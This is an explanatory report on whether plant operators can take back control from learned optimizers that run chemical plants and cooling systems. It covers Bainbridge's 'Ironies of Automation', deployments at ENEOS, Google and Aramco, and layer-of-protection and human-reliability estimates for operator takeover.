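# Human fallback from superhuman AI: what the record of taking over automated plants shows

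## The problem of handing control back to a person

Human fallback is an arrangement in which a person stands ready to take over a task, or to stop it, when the machine doing it fails. Suppose that a learned optimizer, a controller trained from data or by trial and error to improve yield or save energy, has spent several months choosing the settings for a distillation column, the tall vessel in which a refinery or chemical plant separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The column now makes more product with less steam, but it runs at a lower pressure and a faster flow of vapour than any operator on the site has ever used. One night the composition of the feed changes abruptly, the readings leave the range the optimizer can handle, and it switches itself off. An alarm sounds, and an operator who has not adjusted the column by hand for months must take over at these unfamiliar settings.

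Many proposals for keeping advanced AI safe rely on people being able to oversee it and take back control. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) lists "interruptibility and maintaining control" among its practices for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) observes that policymakers and developers have converged on human oversight as a priority, but that people rarely ask whether it is possible in a given system. For industrial plants, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It tells owners to make sure that any process run with AI can revert to traditional automation or manual operation, and warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose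 the skills needed for manual operation.

This report tests the assumption that a person who no longer does a task, and could not do it as well as the machine, can still take it over or end it safely at the moment the machine fails. Process plants have relied on this assumption for decades.

### The layers of plant control

Engineers build plant control in layers, and each layer sends targets to the faster one beneath it. The bottom layer consists of basic feedback loops, which act within seconds. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), a primer from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), lists the three parts of a loop: an instrument that measures something, such as the temperature near the top of the column; a controller that compares the reading with a desired value, the setpoint; and an actuator, often a valve, that makes the correction. Most loops use the PID method,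 which adds together a correction for the present error, one for the error accumulated so far and one for how fast the error is changing. AIChE puts the number of PID loops in the world at about five billion. Without the correction for accumulated error, a loop settles slightly off target, and *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) reports that in the early days of automatic control somebody had to adjust the loop by hand.

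A basic loop looks after one variable, but the variables in a column affect each other: more steam changes the product at the top as well as the bottom. Model predictive control (MPC) works on a scale of minutes and handles them together, using a model of how each input moves each measurement. For one measurement and one valve, the quantity it minimizes has roughly this form:

J = Σ [ q (yₖ − sₖ)² + r (Δuₖ)² ]

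Here yₖ is the predicted reading at future step k, sₖ is its target and Δuₖ is the change in valve position. The weights q and r set the penalties for missing the target and for moving the valve abruptly. The controller finds the best series of moves, applies only the first, then measures again and repeats the calculation, as Control Engineering's *Advanced process control and real-time optimization* describes.

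Real-time optimization comes next, on a scale of hours. It searches for the most profitable steady targets by minimizing feed and energy costs minus the value of the products. According to Skogestad, industry usually has no such layer, and either people do this optimization by hand or engineers build it into the layer below. Some plants now run learned optimizers like the one in the scene, which may therefore be making decisions that a person used to make.

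The difference in speed between control layers matters to an operator who takes over. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that neighbouring layers should differ in speed by a factor of 4 to 10. A simple loop covers about 98% of the distance to a new setpoint in four time constants. An operator who changes setpoints faster than that is reacting to readings that haven't settled.

The safety instrumented system is separate from all this. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, which shut the process down automatically when a reading crosses a limit. It is meant to bring the plant to a safe state, in which the plant does no harm if left alone for as long as recovery takes. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, wants this protection to be sufficiently independent of the control system. It also distinguishes passive protective actions, such as cutting the power, from active ones, such as emergency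 cooling, which have to keep working and so depend on electricity and water.

The human operator watches the layers and can change their targets or switch a controller off. When an upper layer drops out, the basic loops normally hold their last setpoints. The loops are therefore still controlling the column in the scene, but to targets chosen for a feed that is no longer arriving. Control Engineering counts measurement, safety and the basic loops as required in every plant and everything above them as optional, which makes running without the optimizer for a night sound easy.

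### Bainbridge's argument

Handing control back to a person may not be easy, and the classic account of why is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by a psychologist at University College London. It begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient and tries to get rid of the operator. The designer still leaves that same operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, the ones the designer could not think how to automate, and often gives little thought to supporting the operator in doing them.

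The operator now has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails, which requires manual skill. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level quickly and smoothly, with a minimum of actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades with disuse, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a novice again, who must wait to see what each move does and has trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own last correction. Because people take over when something has gone wrong, they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but their skill has faded and they have more to do.

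Operators also lose their knowledge of the plant when they stop controlling it by hand, because people remember what they use and learn how a process behaves by acting on it. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

An operator taking over also needs to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They came away with predictions and plans, for which raw readings are a poor substitute. An operator who has just been called in by an alarm has neither, and must either act on very little information or take time to learn more, which the process may not allow.

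Bainbridge cites laboratory work on vigilance showing that even a highly motivated person can pay effective attention for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Alarms therefore have to monitor the plant instead, and somebody has to notice when the alarms are broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

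The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator must judge whether the computer is doing the job well. Bainbridge calls this monitoring task impossible. The computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does so faster, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the job in the first place, it is hard to say why it should prevail when the two disagree.

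This five-page paper makes an argument without reporting an experiment. The control studies it cites compare experienced with inexperienced operators rather than following the same people through years without practice. Practitioners have since described much the same problem. In *Under the Hood with MPC* (Hebert, 2012), the engineer Richard McCormick, whose firm installs these controllers, says that operators quickly lose the feel for how much to adjust once MPC is out of service. He adds that MPC is not designed for abnormal situations, which is when the operator takes back control of the plant. This is only one engineer's experience, but it directly concerns operators taking over from automation.

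### When nobody ever had the skill

Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues (2015), in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, write that MPC often improves a plant's performance beyond what a skilled operator can achieve. In their example, a paper machine uses two steam pressures to control the moisture of the paper at two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target, and one steam pressure reaches its limit. Two separate control loops would bring the first moisture back to its target but leave the second off target. MPC instead lets the first fall below its target, because that brings the second closer. This is correct, but it looks like an overreaction to many operators. Forbes and colleagues warn that operators who do not understand such moves may turn the controller off, possibly for the rest of the shift, or else leave everything to it and blame it for every problem.

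Neither habit is safe, because the strange move is sometimes wrong. *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC) and Human Operators* (Ranjan and Kaisare, 2020) notes that during failures and disturbances the controller's actions can be completely inappropriate, and the operator then has to override them. So the operator must tell surprising good moves from surprising bad ones, which is hard even with two moistures.

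A superhuman optimizer makes it harder to hand control back to a person. "Superhuman" here means better than the best people at a given task, though not necessarily in every situation within that task. The optimizer may outperform everyone on ordinary days and fail on a feed it has never processed. Bainbridge's operator had lost a skill, which is called deskilling, but the operator in the scene never had the skill of running the column at its current operating point (its combination of temperatures, pressures and flows). Nobody else had it either, so there is no experienced colleague to consult.

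Bainbridge's remedies are much less useful here. One was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, but doing so at the old settings maintains their old skill without teaching them how the plant behaves at the new settings. The other was practice on a simulator, but as Bainbridge conceded, nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Operators may also have less time to respond. McCormick describes a "safety cushion" that operators leave between a process and its limits, and that MPC removes. In a column, one such limit is flooding, when rising vapour holds the liquid up and the separation fails. The closer the optimizer runs the column to flooding, the sooner the operator has to respond correctly.

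However, the operator does not have to match the optimizer, only to bring the column back to settings that people know, and losing some yield for a night is tolerable. General knowledge still applies. For example, cutting the steam relieves a column that is close to flooding, whether a person or the optimizer chose the settings. The missing skill matters most when there is no safe way back from the machine's operating point to a familiar one, or when a person cannot find it in time. Whether that is so will differ between systems, so settling it requires looking at individual cases.

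### Four fallbacks and five conditions

People use "human control" to mean four different things. In a takeover, a person assumes the machine's task and continues it from the state the machine left, as when the operator steers the column by hand. In a halt, the machine stops and nobody continues its task, so the steam and feed are shut off. A pause suspends activity for a set time, after which people resume it by a known procedure. The operator might stop the feed and send all the condensed vapour back into the column for an hour while the laboratory tests a sample. In a rollback, an older or simpler automatic system takes over the task, such as last year's MPC.

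CISA's call for a return to "traditional automation or manual" covers both rollback and takeover, which can fail for different reasons. A rollback requires little manual work from the operator, but the old controller has to handle a state its designers may never have considered. Bainbridge recommends halting the process automatically wherever that is simple and cheap. A person can halt it if there are several minutes in which to act. Failures that develop within seconds, as in a pressurized water reactor, require a reliable automatic response. If none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the plant.

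Researchers now study the same choice for AI agents. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) takes the case of an agent that writes software and has begun to make small errors. The supervisor decides how much to check and when to move control between agent and human, and in the model the human, once in charge, chooses the productive action. Whether a real person could choose well from that point is a further matter. It depends on five conditions:

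1. Timely notice: the person learns of the failure while there is still time to act. A controller that opens a cooling valve wider and wider to offset a fault keeps the temperature looking normal until the valve can open no further, which is what Bainbridge meant by automatic control "camouflaging" a failure.
2. Understanding of the present state: the person knows what the system is doing now and where it is heading. Operators who have learned to read a plant through computer displays may find, in Bainbridge's example, that an emergency takes the displays away.
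3. Skill to act from that state: the person can choose the right moves and carry them out. An operator who knows that the steam must come down, but not by how much, can set the whole column swinging.
4. A reachable safe state: some harmless condition exists, and the person can get the system there from where it is. A pilot cannot switch off an aircraft in the air and has to stabilize it first.
5. Independence from the failed AI: the person's alarms, readings and controls still work when the AI does not. A stop button that sends its command through the optimizer's own computer is useless once that computer hangs.

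The fallbacks differ in how much they depend on these conditions. A halt needs hardly any skill if a safe state is close by, but it may do harm if no safe state is within reach. A takeover needs notice, understanding and skill together. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that learn to act in the physical world, adds that a human takeover requires a defined transition and a time limit on the handover, and that an alert alone does not establish safety.

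## Learned controllers that already run plants

A real distillation column comes close to the fictional one in the opening scene. In January 2022, a learned controller took over two valves on the column, in Yokkaichi, Japan, and it is still in use. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR at the time and now belongs to ENEOS Materials.

### A distillation column in Japan

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. The two valves have to keep the liquid level steady, because swings spoil the product, and use as much waste heat as possible, to save steam. Rain or snow can make both harder. Neither PID loops nor the plant's more advanced control had managed this, so operators adjusted the valves themselves about every 15 minutes. That figure comes from an ENEOS manager's conference talk,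 reported in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The article was sponsored by Yokogawa, the control-system maker that supplied the optimizer.

Yokogawa's controller uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and learns which actions score well. Trial and error on a live column would be expensive and dangerous, so the engineers built a simulator of the plant and trained the controller there. They compared its choices with past operating data, including data from periods when something had gone wrong, and asked veteran operators whether its instructions made sense. For six months the operators read its recommendations and typed in the settings they accepted. The engineers connected it directly to the valves only after those six months.

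The first long test lasted 35 days. Yokogawa (2022) described the operators' role as monitoring only, with "basically, no human intervention" required. After almost a year, Yokogawa (2023) announced with ENEOS that ENEOS had formally adopted the controller. They reported that it had kept working through seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and used 40% less steam than manual control. The steam figure is the companies' own, and it is relative to what operators had used to hold the liquid level, not to the whole plant's consumption.

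Fixed rules limit what the controller may do, and the plant keeps its existing alarms, emergency shutdown devices and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), written for Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, explains that the controller runs on a separate station that exchanges data with the main control system. If that station crashes, the operators should still have their screens and valves, so this arrangement largely meets the condition of independence. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), by the Japanese regulators in the Liaison Council of Three Ministries, includes the JSR project among its seven cases. Its diagrams show a similar arrangement, with an external check on the AI's output and a set of interlocks and alarms separate from the AI.

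What happens when the controller stops is less reassuring. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff explains that if things go wrong they can simply stop the AI and return to normal operation of the control system. For these two valves, however, normal operation meant a person adjusting them every quarter of an hour, because the automatic methods had failed. So stopping the AI here leads to a takeover, although it sounds like a rollback. (There is a rollback for new versions of the AI: if one performs badly, the plant can return to the current version.)

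Operators used to get about 96 rounds of practice a day at this job, which they lost when the controller took over. The staff also say that the controller operates both valves at once, which a person cannot do, and that it sometimes makes moves "that humans would never think of". They see this as a chance to learn from it, and they may be right. But during the 35 days, several operators were so nervous about its moves that they phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop it. In an emergency, such a call would use up some of the time available to act.

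Masataka Masutani, JSR's head of production technology, said one reason for adopting such technology was that experienced plant staff were ageing and there was a lack of people to replace them. Bainbridge's worry about the last generation of manual operators applies here, because that generation is now retiring from the plant.

### Cooling at Google and in commercial buildings

Google's data centres also moved from advice to control. In 2016 the company built a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators then applied themselves. The operators found that this took too much effort and asked whether the savings were possible without it. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system. Every five minutes, neural networks receive readings from thousands of sensors and predict how possible actions would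 affect energy use. The system discards low-confidence actions, checks the best remaining one against the operators' limits and sends it to the data centre, where the local control system checks it again. Google reported that the saving rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months, measured against the centres' past performance.

When this controller exits, the cooling passes to on-site rules that engineers wrote earlier, so nobody has to start choosing pump speeds by hand. Google designed this rollback to be smooth so that the equipment would not receive sudden changes. An operator can order the exit at any time, and a breach of the safety limits triggers it automatically.

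Later writers have been cautious about Google's results. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites criticism that the company's 2016 claim of a 40% saving lacked peer review. It contrasts this with a well-documented 17.9% cost reduction from model predictive control at Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning. The label matters little here, because a controller that learned from data can leave a plant in an unfamiliar state whatever its method.

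*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), from the same line of work, gives a much fuller account of what happens at an exit. It reports tests of a related controller on the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use building with shops, flats and a clinic. The controller chose 12 settings every five minutes, within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting temperatures, flows and other readings. Each test lasted three months, with the learned controller and the existing rules in charge on alternate days. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, even though engineers had first tuned the existing rules. These are the developers' own measurements, but the comparison is fair because both controllers faced similar weather and demand.

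Luo and colleagues list three ways for the learned controller to lose control:

- It breaks a limit by more than the tolerated amount.
- It produces no action at all, because of a software bug or because the limits contradict each other.
- Somebody on either side becomes uncomfortable with its recommendations and switches it off.

In each case, control returns to the old rules, and the AI cannot resume until a person flips a switch. The second kind of exit could happen without any unusual event in the building. Facility managers had never had to write down all their limits precisely, and some combinations of limits left the controller with no permitted action.

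The controller also learned to correct for faulty sensors. In one case the sensor inside a chiller, the machine that cools the water, read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller therefore set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the supply to 45 °F. A person taking over would see a setting two degrees above the limit and might well think it was a mistake and lower it. Here that would only waste some electricity, but in a process with less tolerance the same misunderstanding could do more harm.

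### Several agents at a gas plant

The newest and least documented of these deployments is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated learning agents now control acid gas removal there. The removal unit uses an amine solvent to take contaminants such as hydrogen sulphide out of natural gas, and steam to clean the solvent for reuse. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* calls this unit one of the most dynamic and energy-intensive parts of a gas plant.

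Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases, connecting them to the existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. The company reports that the unit used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and around 5% less electricity, and needed far fewer manual interventions. These are the vendor's initial figures, from an evaluation that was still in progress. The announcement does not describe how operators ran the unit before or what they do if the agents stop. Using several agents also makes a new kind of failure possible, in which one stops while the others keep running. The operator would then be working alongside controllers trained to run with the agent that stopped.

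### The missing record of takeovers

None of these companies has published a record of how often people took over from its learned controllers, what state the plant was in, and what the result was. ENEOS comes closest, as its manager said that the 35-day test ran without a manual takeover. Luo and colleagues mention occasions when their controller was "kicked out" of control, but give no count. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms.

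The lack of public reports is weak evidence that there has been no major accident, since one at a chemical plant would be hard to hide. It provides very little evidence about smaller failures. A takeover that ruined a day's product would leave no public trace unless the vendor or the customer disclosed it, and neither has much reason to.

Even 35 days without a takeover would be weak evidence that takeovers are rare. If they occurred at random at a constant rate, such a run would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one every 12 days (35 divided by 3). The longer record is stronger evidence, since ENEOS reports more than four years of use without problems related to the model. But operators may still have taken over for other reasons, such as a failed sensor or valve. If they never took over, nobody has yet tested whether they can.

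The operators have probably had some practice. The column has been shut down regularly for maintenance, and they may have run it by hand while restarting it. But starting a cold column by a written procedure is a different job from taking over a hot one during a disturbance.

The cooling experiments contain better material. Alternating daily for three months means up to about 90 planned handovers per building, about half of them from the learned controller to the old rules. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover from their comparison so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's result. That was sensible for measuring energy, but it left out the period that would show how well the old rules coped with the state the learned controller had left.

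### How optimization shortens the time to act

Optimizers reduce the safety margin that the MPC engineer Richard McCormick described. Pier Vittorio Rebba, a manager at the automation company ABB, calls such a margin good judgement in Smart Industry's *Autonomy is a journey, not a switch*. But he writes that financial pressure pushes processes towards boundaries that a cautious operator would rightly avoid.

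The effect on a takeover is simple to calculate. The time available is the margin divided by the speed at which a disturbance uses it up:

time to act = margin ÷ rate of loss

Suppose a disturbance uses up 0.5 percentage points of margin a minute. An operator with a margin of 10 points has 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 minutes before the process reaches its limit. If an optimizer has reduced the margin to 2 points, the operator has 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 minutes. If it takes five minutes to notice the alarm and work out what is going on, the first operator has 15 minutes left, but the second is a minute too late. These numbers are illustrative, and none of the companies above has published the margins at which its controller runs.

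The steadiness usually used to justify a smaller margin comes from the optimizer, so it may disappear when the optimizer fails. If a reading varies by 5 points under manual control and by 1 point under the optimizer, a 10-point margin under manual control and a 2-point margin under the optimizer are both twice the normal variation, and equally safe in ordinary running. But when the optimizer fails, the reading may start to vary by 5 points again, with only 2 points of margin left.

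Gary Rathwell, an engineer with more than 40 years' experience, describes an extreme case in PERA's *Process Plant Optimization Using AI*. By 1980, digital control could run a high-pressure polyethylene reactor more efficiently than people could, but if it failed, no operator could control the pressure quickly enough. An abrupt shutdown would also have been dangerous. Instead of relying on operators as the fallback, the engineers used fast automatic sequences that recognized the plant's state and brought the plant to a safe one.

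There is also a good case that learned controllers make plants safer. By keeping the process steady, they may prevent many of the upsets that would otherwise need a person, and they replace manual adjustments, each of which is a chance to make a mistake. Suppose a manually run unit has 12 serious upsets a year and operators mishandle 1 in 100, for an average of 0.12 failures a year. With an optimizer, the unit has only 2 upsets a year, but the operators are out of practice and have less time to respond. If they mishandle 1 in 20, the average falls to 0.10, making the plant slightly safer than before. If they mishandle 1 in 10, it rises to 0.20. Fewer takeovers can therefore make up for harder ones, up to a point, but finding that point for a real plant would require records that nobody has published.

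Today's controllers also have less freedom than the one in the opening scene. ENEOS constrains its controller with fixed rules, and Google deliberately kept its own within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. These limits mean that an operator who takes over will usually find the plant near familiar conditions. That will remain true only while the limits stay tight, and Google wrote in 2018 that it would widen its controller's range as the technology matured.

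### Proving the fallback in advance

One proposal from AI safety discussions would require a plant to demonstrate human fallback before it relies on the AI, and again at intervals. In each test, the plant would switch the AI off and its staff would have to run the unit safely for, say, 72 hours. The plant would measure how long they take to bring the unit under stable manual control, against a target such as 30 minutes, and how many mistakes they make. It would also track how many of the staff had ever taken part in such a test. After a real failure, the AI would return at first only as an adviser.

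The cooling experiments show that frequent switching is practical, at least where the fallback is automatic and a mistake only makes a building too warm. At a chemical plant, a drill uses steam, may waste some product and carries some risk, so managers will be tempted to hold it on a quiet day after moving the unit to comfortable settings. That would only test whether people can still run the old process. A useful drill has to start from the settings the AI normally uses, with the safety margin it normally leaves. A plant that considers such a drill too dangerous even with engineers standing by should not rely on an operator to take over from those settings alone at night.

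## How safety engineers rate a human operator as a safeguard

Process plants already have a standard way of deciding how far to rely on a human operator. Safety engineers treat the operator's response to an alarm as one safeguard among several, estimate how often it will fail, and check whether the plant is still safe enough. They developed their figures for controllers whose failures a crew could train for, but the arithmetic works for any controller, including a learned optimizer.

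### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, begins with an initiating event, which would lead to an accident if nothing stopped it, and an estimate of how many times a year it happens. The analyst then lists the protection layers, the safeguards that can each stop the accident independently of the others and of whatever caused the trouble. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. Multiplying these together gives the expected number of accidents a year:

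accident frequency = event frequency × p₁ × p₂ × …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the optimizer on the column from the opening scene drops out dangerously 0.2 times a year, or once every five years. The operator fails to recover the column 1 time in 10, and the automatic shutdown fails 1 time in 100. This gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002 accidents a year, or one every 5,000 years. If the company's target for an accident this serious is no more than 0.001 a year, the column meets it by a factor of five. A complete analysis repeats the calculation for every event that could cause the same accident and adds up the results. It may also allow for the chance that escaping vapour does not ignite, or that nobody is nearby.

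Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose 1 dropout in 50 comes from a failed pressure sensor, and the optimizer, the operator's screen and the shutdown all rely on that sensor. Those dropouts defeat both the operator and the shutdown. They alone cause 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 accidents a year, four times the target, however good the operator is.

It is harder to show that a person is independent of the other safeguards than to show that a valve is. HSE's laboratory, HSL (2016), warned that demonstrating this is "problematic", because the operator both controls the process and is supposed to reduce the risk when control fails. HSL also asks what happens if the operator relies on the ordinary control system's sensor for the alarm, or acts through equipment that belongs to another layer. In the column, an operator might respond to flooding by closing the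 same steam valve that the automatic shutdown would close. If that valve sticks, both layers fail together, so the plant really had only one layer where two had been counted.

### When a person counts as a layer

The figure of 1 in 10 is a convention. HSE assumes it for an operator in a well-designed system, and says that 1 in 100 is the best a plant may be able to achieve. Reaching 1 in 100 requires exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, which the company must then monitor and review. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* also uses 1 in 10 as a threshold. If a company claims that an operator's response to an alarm cuts the risk by more than a factor of 10, the sensor, alarm, person and valve together count as a safety instrumented system and must meet the standard for one. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes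 a tool for checking whether an operator deserves one "credit", a failure probability of 0.1, but does not cover claims for two credits.

An operator has to earn that credit. EEMUA's *Publication 191* (2024), an industry guide to alarm systems, is now in its fourth edition, and HSE summarizes what an earlier one required of a safety alarm:

- The operator can tell the alarm from all others, and it has the highest priority and stays in view for as long as it is active.
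- There is a written response, "simple, obvious and invariant", in which the operator has had training.
- The alarm is independent of the process control system, unless that system also has a safety rating.
- The company states what workload and performance it is claiming for the operator, and verifies them.

Operators also need enough time to respond. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* calls for alarms to be set so that operators can finish their response before the situation escalates. They need time to decide as well as act, and a controller that runs close to a limit leaves them less of it, as the calculation of margin and time showed. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* adds that a valid layer must be auditable. A takeover is hard to audit if it has never happened or the company did not record it.

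The requirement for an invariant response matters most here. "When this alarm sounds, press the shutdown button" is simple, obvious and the same every time. Steering a column back from settings that only an optimizer has used is not, because the right move depends on where the optimizer left it. An operator's halt could therefore earn the usual credit, provided that it does not depend on the same valve as the automatic shutdown. A takeover could not earn that credit, and under a strict reading of the rules it earns none, which leaves 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 accidents a year, twice the target.

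That may be too harsh, since an experienced operator would surely rescue the column some of the time. An analyst who wants to allow for this needs an estimate of how often.

### Putting a number on human error

One source of such estimates is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which the engineer Jerry Williams proposed in 1985. The analyst matches the job to one of nine generic tasks, each with a nominal probability of error. Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*, reproduce the full list. Four of the nine could describe the operator's job in the column:

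| Generic task | Nominal probability of error |
|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed, with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 |
| Moving a system to a new or original state in one attempt, without procedures or supervision | 0.26 |
| Complex, needing a high level of understanding and skill | 0.16 |
| Moving a system to a new or original state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 |

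The analyst then looks through 38 conditions that make errors more likely. Each has a maximum multiplier, such as 17 for an unfamiliar situation and 11 for a shortage of time. The analyst judges what proportion of the maximum applies, from 0 to 1, and calculates:

P = P₀ × Π [ (mᵢ − 1) aᵢ + 1 ]

Here P₀ is the nominal probability, mᵢ is the multiplier for condition i and aᵢ is the proportion that applies. If the result is above 1, the analyst treats it as 1.

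Suppose the plant has a written procedure for running the column by hand. The analyst then starts from an error probability of 0.003, which makes the job look almost routine. But the settings are unfamiliar and time is short, and the analyst judges that both conditions apply at half strength. Unfamiliarity contributes (17 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 9 and time pressure (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6, so the probability of error is 0.003 × 9 × 6 = 0.16. A colleague who thinks both conditions apply in full gets 0.003 × 17 × 11 = 0.56. On the colleague's assumptions, having the procedure makes almost no difference.

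One weakness of HEART is that two assessors can reach very different results for the same task, according to Bell and Holroyd's *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (2009). They also warn against counting a condition twice. An analyst who starts from an error probability of 0.55 has already allowed for unfamiliarity and haste, and should not also multiply by the factors for those conditions.

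An older method, THERP, pays more attention to time. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set it out in a 1983 handbook for the American nuclear regulator. The analyst breaks a job into small steps, looks up an error probability for each, adjusts it for factors such as stress, and adds up the probabilities of the paths that end in failure. The handbook also gives the probability that a control-room crew will fail to diagnose an abnormal event, which falls as the crew has more time. The nominal value is 1 at one minute, 0.1 at 10 minutes, 0.01 at 20 and 0.001 at 30. The last three each carry an uncertainty factor of 10, so the value at 20 minutes could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1.

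On THERP's curve, an optimizer that cuts the time for diagnosis from 20 minutes to 10 makes the crew ten times as likely to fail. But the curve describes trained crews dealing with the kinds of events that nuclear plants prepare for. Extra time may help much less when operators do not know what normal looks like at the current settings, and the curve does not account for this.

Williams compiled HEART before there were searchable databases. To check its multipliers, Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, went through some 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable data. They kept 32 of the 38 multipliers, some only because no published evidence contradicted them. They raised the multiplier for severe emotional stress from 1.3 to 2 and added one for the time of day, since people are about 2.4 times as likely to make an error at three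 in the morning as at four in the afternoon. A separate check found the nominal probabilities about right overall, but the evidence was thin for the very low and very high ones, including the highest, 0.55.

Bell and Holroyd describe the one large test of the methods against reality, in which 30 practitioners each estimated error rates for 30 tasks whose true rates the researchers knew. Ten used HEART, ten THERP and ten JHEDI. The estimates correlated with the true values, and no method beat the others. *Estimating the impact of label design*, which applies HEART to errors in giving medicines, reports that, on average, 72% of the estimates came within a factor of 10 of the true rate. That accuracy is respectable for predicting human behaviour, but 0.1 and 0.55 are well within a factor of 10 of each other, and the choice between them can decide whether the column passes.

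HSE's guidance on alarms does not cover how to choose a figure for the operator, and HSE warns that HEART needs expert users. Better data may come from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, whose staff have collected newer evidence on human error to support a replacement method. Nobody has measured operators taking over from optimizers, so for now 0.55 is best treated as a reasoned guess about a large class of tasks.

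### The column with a pessimistic estimate

HEART's value for an unfamiliar task done at speed is 0.55, which makes the column's risk 0.2 × 0.55 × 0.01 = 0.0011 accidents a year, slightly above the target of 0.001. The first analyst's value of 0.16 gives 0.00032, well below the target. HEART's range of 0.35 to 0.97 for this task gives 0.0007 to 0.0019, so the column could meet or miss the target.

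The calculation is more useful for showing how little the plant's safety depended on its operator. The column meets the target as long as the operator succeeds at least half the time. The shutdown reduces the risk by a factor of 100, compared with a factor of 10 for even a good operator.

If the company improved the shutdown so that it failed 1 time in 1,000, the risk would be 0.0002 with no credit for the operator, the same as with the original shutdown and a good operator. Engineers know how to build and test such a shutdown, but nobody knows how to train a person reliably for settings that only a machine has run. This solution works only if shutting down is safe, and the target would have to account for any upset the shutdown itself causes. Where stopping is dangerous, the company still needs a competent person.

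### Experiments on taking back control

HEART's figure covers unfamiliar tasks in general. Experiments on automation have tested the narrower question of whether people do a task worse because a machine was doing it until just before they took over.

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, several of whom worked on the meta-analysis, defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A machine that chooses an action and carries it out has a higher degree of automation than one that only collects and analyses information. For the meta-analysis, researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people performed, counting differences that were not statistically significant as ties, and then calculated the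 correlation between the two rankings. A value of +1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse.

While the automation worked, the “degree of automation” and performance had an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments. When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34 across nine. People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall with more automation, averaging −0.29 across eleven. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, since the higher the tree, the farther it falls. It was strongest in six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that chooses actions, where the correlation with manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90. A learned optimizer that sets valves directly is the kind that chooses actions. However, not all six experiments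 measured manual performance, so the −0.90 figure rests on very few.

These correlations also show only the direction of the effect. The analysis used ranks, so a small but reliable drop in performance counts as much as a disastrous one, and an engineer cannot convert a correlation of −0.34 into a probability of failure on demand.

Jamieson and Skraaning raise a different objection in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, that the participants in all but four of the 18 experiments were students, usually doing laboratory tasks they had just learned. The effect almost vanishes in the few experiments with professionals, and one with air traffic controllers found no effect on any measure. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full control-room simulator. With more automation, the operators did their main task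 equally well and were more aware of the situation. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports the work at length.

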